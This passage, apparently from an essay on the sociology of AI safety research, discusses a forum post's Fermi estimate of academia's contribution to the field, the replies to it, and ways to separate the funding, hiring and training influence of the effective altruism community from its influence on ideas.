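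In about 2020, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated how much academia contributed to AI safety compared with "EA safety", meaning work by independent researchers and organisations such as MIRI and the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. Perhaps a third of EA safety took place at universities, and the writer left this out of the academic total to avoid counting it twice.

The model started with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and multiplied this by the share of their work that was relevant:

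relevant share = (C × O × L) + (S × L)

Here C is the share of AI work that aims to make systems more capable, and S is the share that aims at short-term safety. O is the part of capabilities work that also helps short-term safety, and L is the part of short-term safety work that also helps long-term safety. The model treated a unit of this academic work as 80% less effective than a unit of work aimed explicitly at AGI.

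Suppose there are 90,000 academics, with C at 90%, S at 2%, O at 5% and L at 10%. The relevant share is then 0.65%, or 585 researchers, which the 80% discount reduces to 117. By comparison, the author counted 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum since late 2018 and knew that 37 of them worked full-time. The author concluded that academia contributed at least as much as EA safety, to within an order of magnitude, but had little confidence in the exact numbers.

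Most of the replies were about the discount. One commenter thought that working on a relevant topic without knowing about the larger risk might reduce the work's usefulness by only 10%, but wouldn't have been too surprised by 98%. In the example above, a 10% discount leaves the equivalent of 527 researchers, compared with 12 at 98%. Another commenter gave about a 30% chance that the post was roughly right about the relative contributions, and guessed that EA safety did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. This commenter thought that alignment needs focused attention and that people trying to do something else will rarely solve its core problems.

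The same commenter pointed out that the post listed nine academic contributions from two decades, then two from EA safety in a single year that its author considered more significant. The author replied that the nine were just examples, not the result of a systematic search. Others argued that incidental work was important. One was deploying AI models in hospital radiology clinics and had to build more models to catch unusual images, because the originals weren't robust enough. But this commenter also thought that more than 90% of research on explaining AI systems did very little to show how they work inside.

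The author later said the post's numbers were probably wrong but its argument was sound. That seems fair, although the argument concerns parallel work, not borrowing. It bears on whether the field could have reached its ideas without the forum community, and the answer depends on which ideas matter. Someone who considers robustness central to safety will conclude that academia would have done much of the work alone, while someone who thinks deceptive systems are the main problem will see far more dependence in the same history.

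### Money, jobs and training

A community can also influence research by paying for it, hiring researchers or training them. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied these connections through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that several overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future form one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its recruitment and research reinforce each other.

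A computer science student might join a student group, read *Superintelligence*, and discover forums that discuss AI's future. The student might then choose a career in reducing AI risk, get a job building language models at a company, and read safety research on the forums in the evenings. The student could go on to write ten papers without citing a forum post, even though the forums had helped determine what all ten were about. Reference lists would miss this influence, but interviews and career histories might reveal it.

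The study also has limits as evidence of dependence. Ahmed and colleagues describe one community and don't examine parallel ones in depth, so they can't show how much that community matters to a robustness researcher outside it. They call its ideas foundational to AI safety, which is much easier to defend if "AI safety" means the field that this community built. The study also appeared in a special issue critical of the industry. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes the issue's argument that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what can appear in mainstream computer science publications. If that is true, the same limits affect which works those publications cite.

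Researchers need to measure funding separately from intellectual influence because money can change which questions people study without supplying any ideas. For example, a funder might choose between two proposals that academics devised on their own. The grant would explain why one project went ahead, but the ideas would be the applicants' own. Conversely, a professor with no outside funding might change her research after reading a forum post. Funding acknowledgments would show the link to the funder in the first case but not the forum's influence in the second.

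The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX offers a possible test of whether funding kept researchers on their subjects. Its Future Fund gave money to many organisations and projects connected with the community in 2022, then dissolved after the exchange went bankrupt. Ahmed and colleagues report that the community was still thriving afterwards. An analyst could compare researchers who lost grants with similar researchers who had other funding. If those who lost grants changed subjects, money had probably kept them on the old ones. If they found other support and stayed on the same subjects, their interest in the ideas didn't depend on that funder.

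Training is harder to separate from ideas, since a mentor may supply both a training place and a research question. One person who runs online programmes, responding to the stories in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, noticed how often personal connections and direct encouragement to work on a specific thing had mattered, and these often came from workshops and other in-person events. A suggestion made at a workshop produces no citation, and the participant may later cite a respectable paper for the same idea.

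Some researchers never publish in the literature that citation studies cover. One person who had worked on alignment full-time for two years said on LessWrong that he had written no peer-reviewed papers about that work and had no immediate plans to. If his ideas reach machine learning, it will be through readers, colleagues or other people's papers. An analyst could ask a random sample of safety-paper authors where each project's question came from, who paid for the work, and who trained them, and record the three answers separately.
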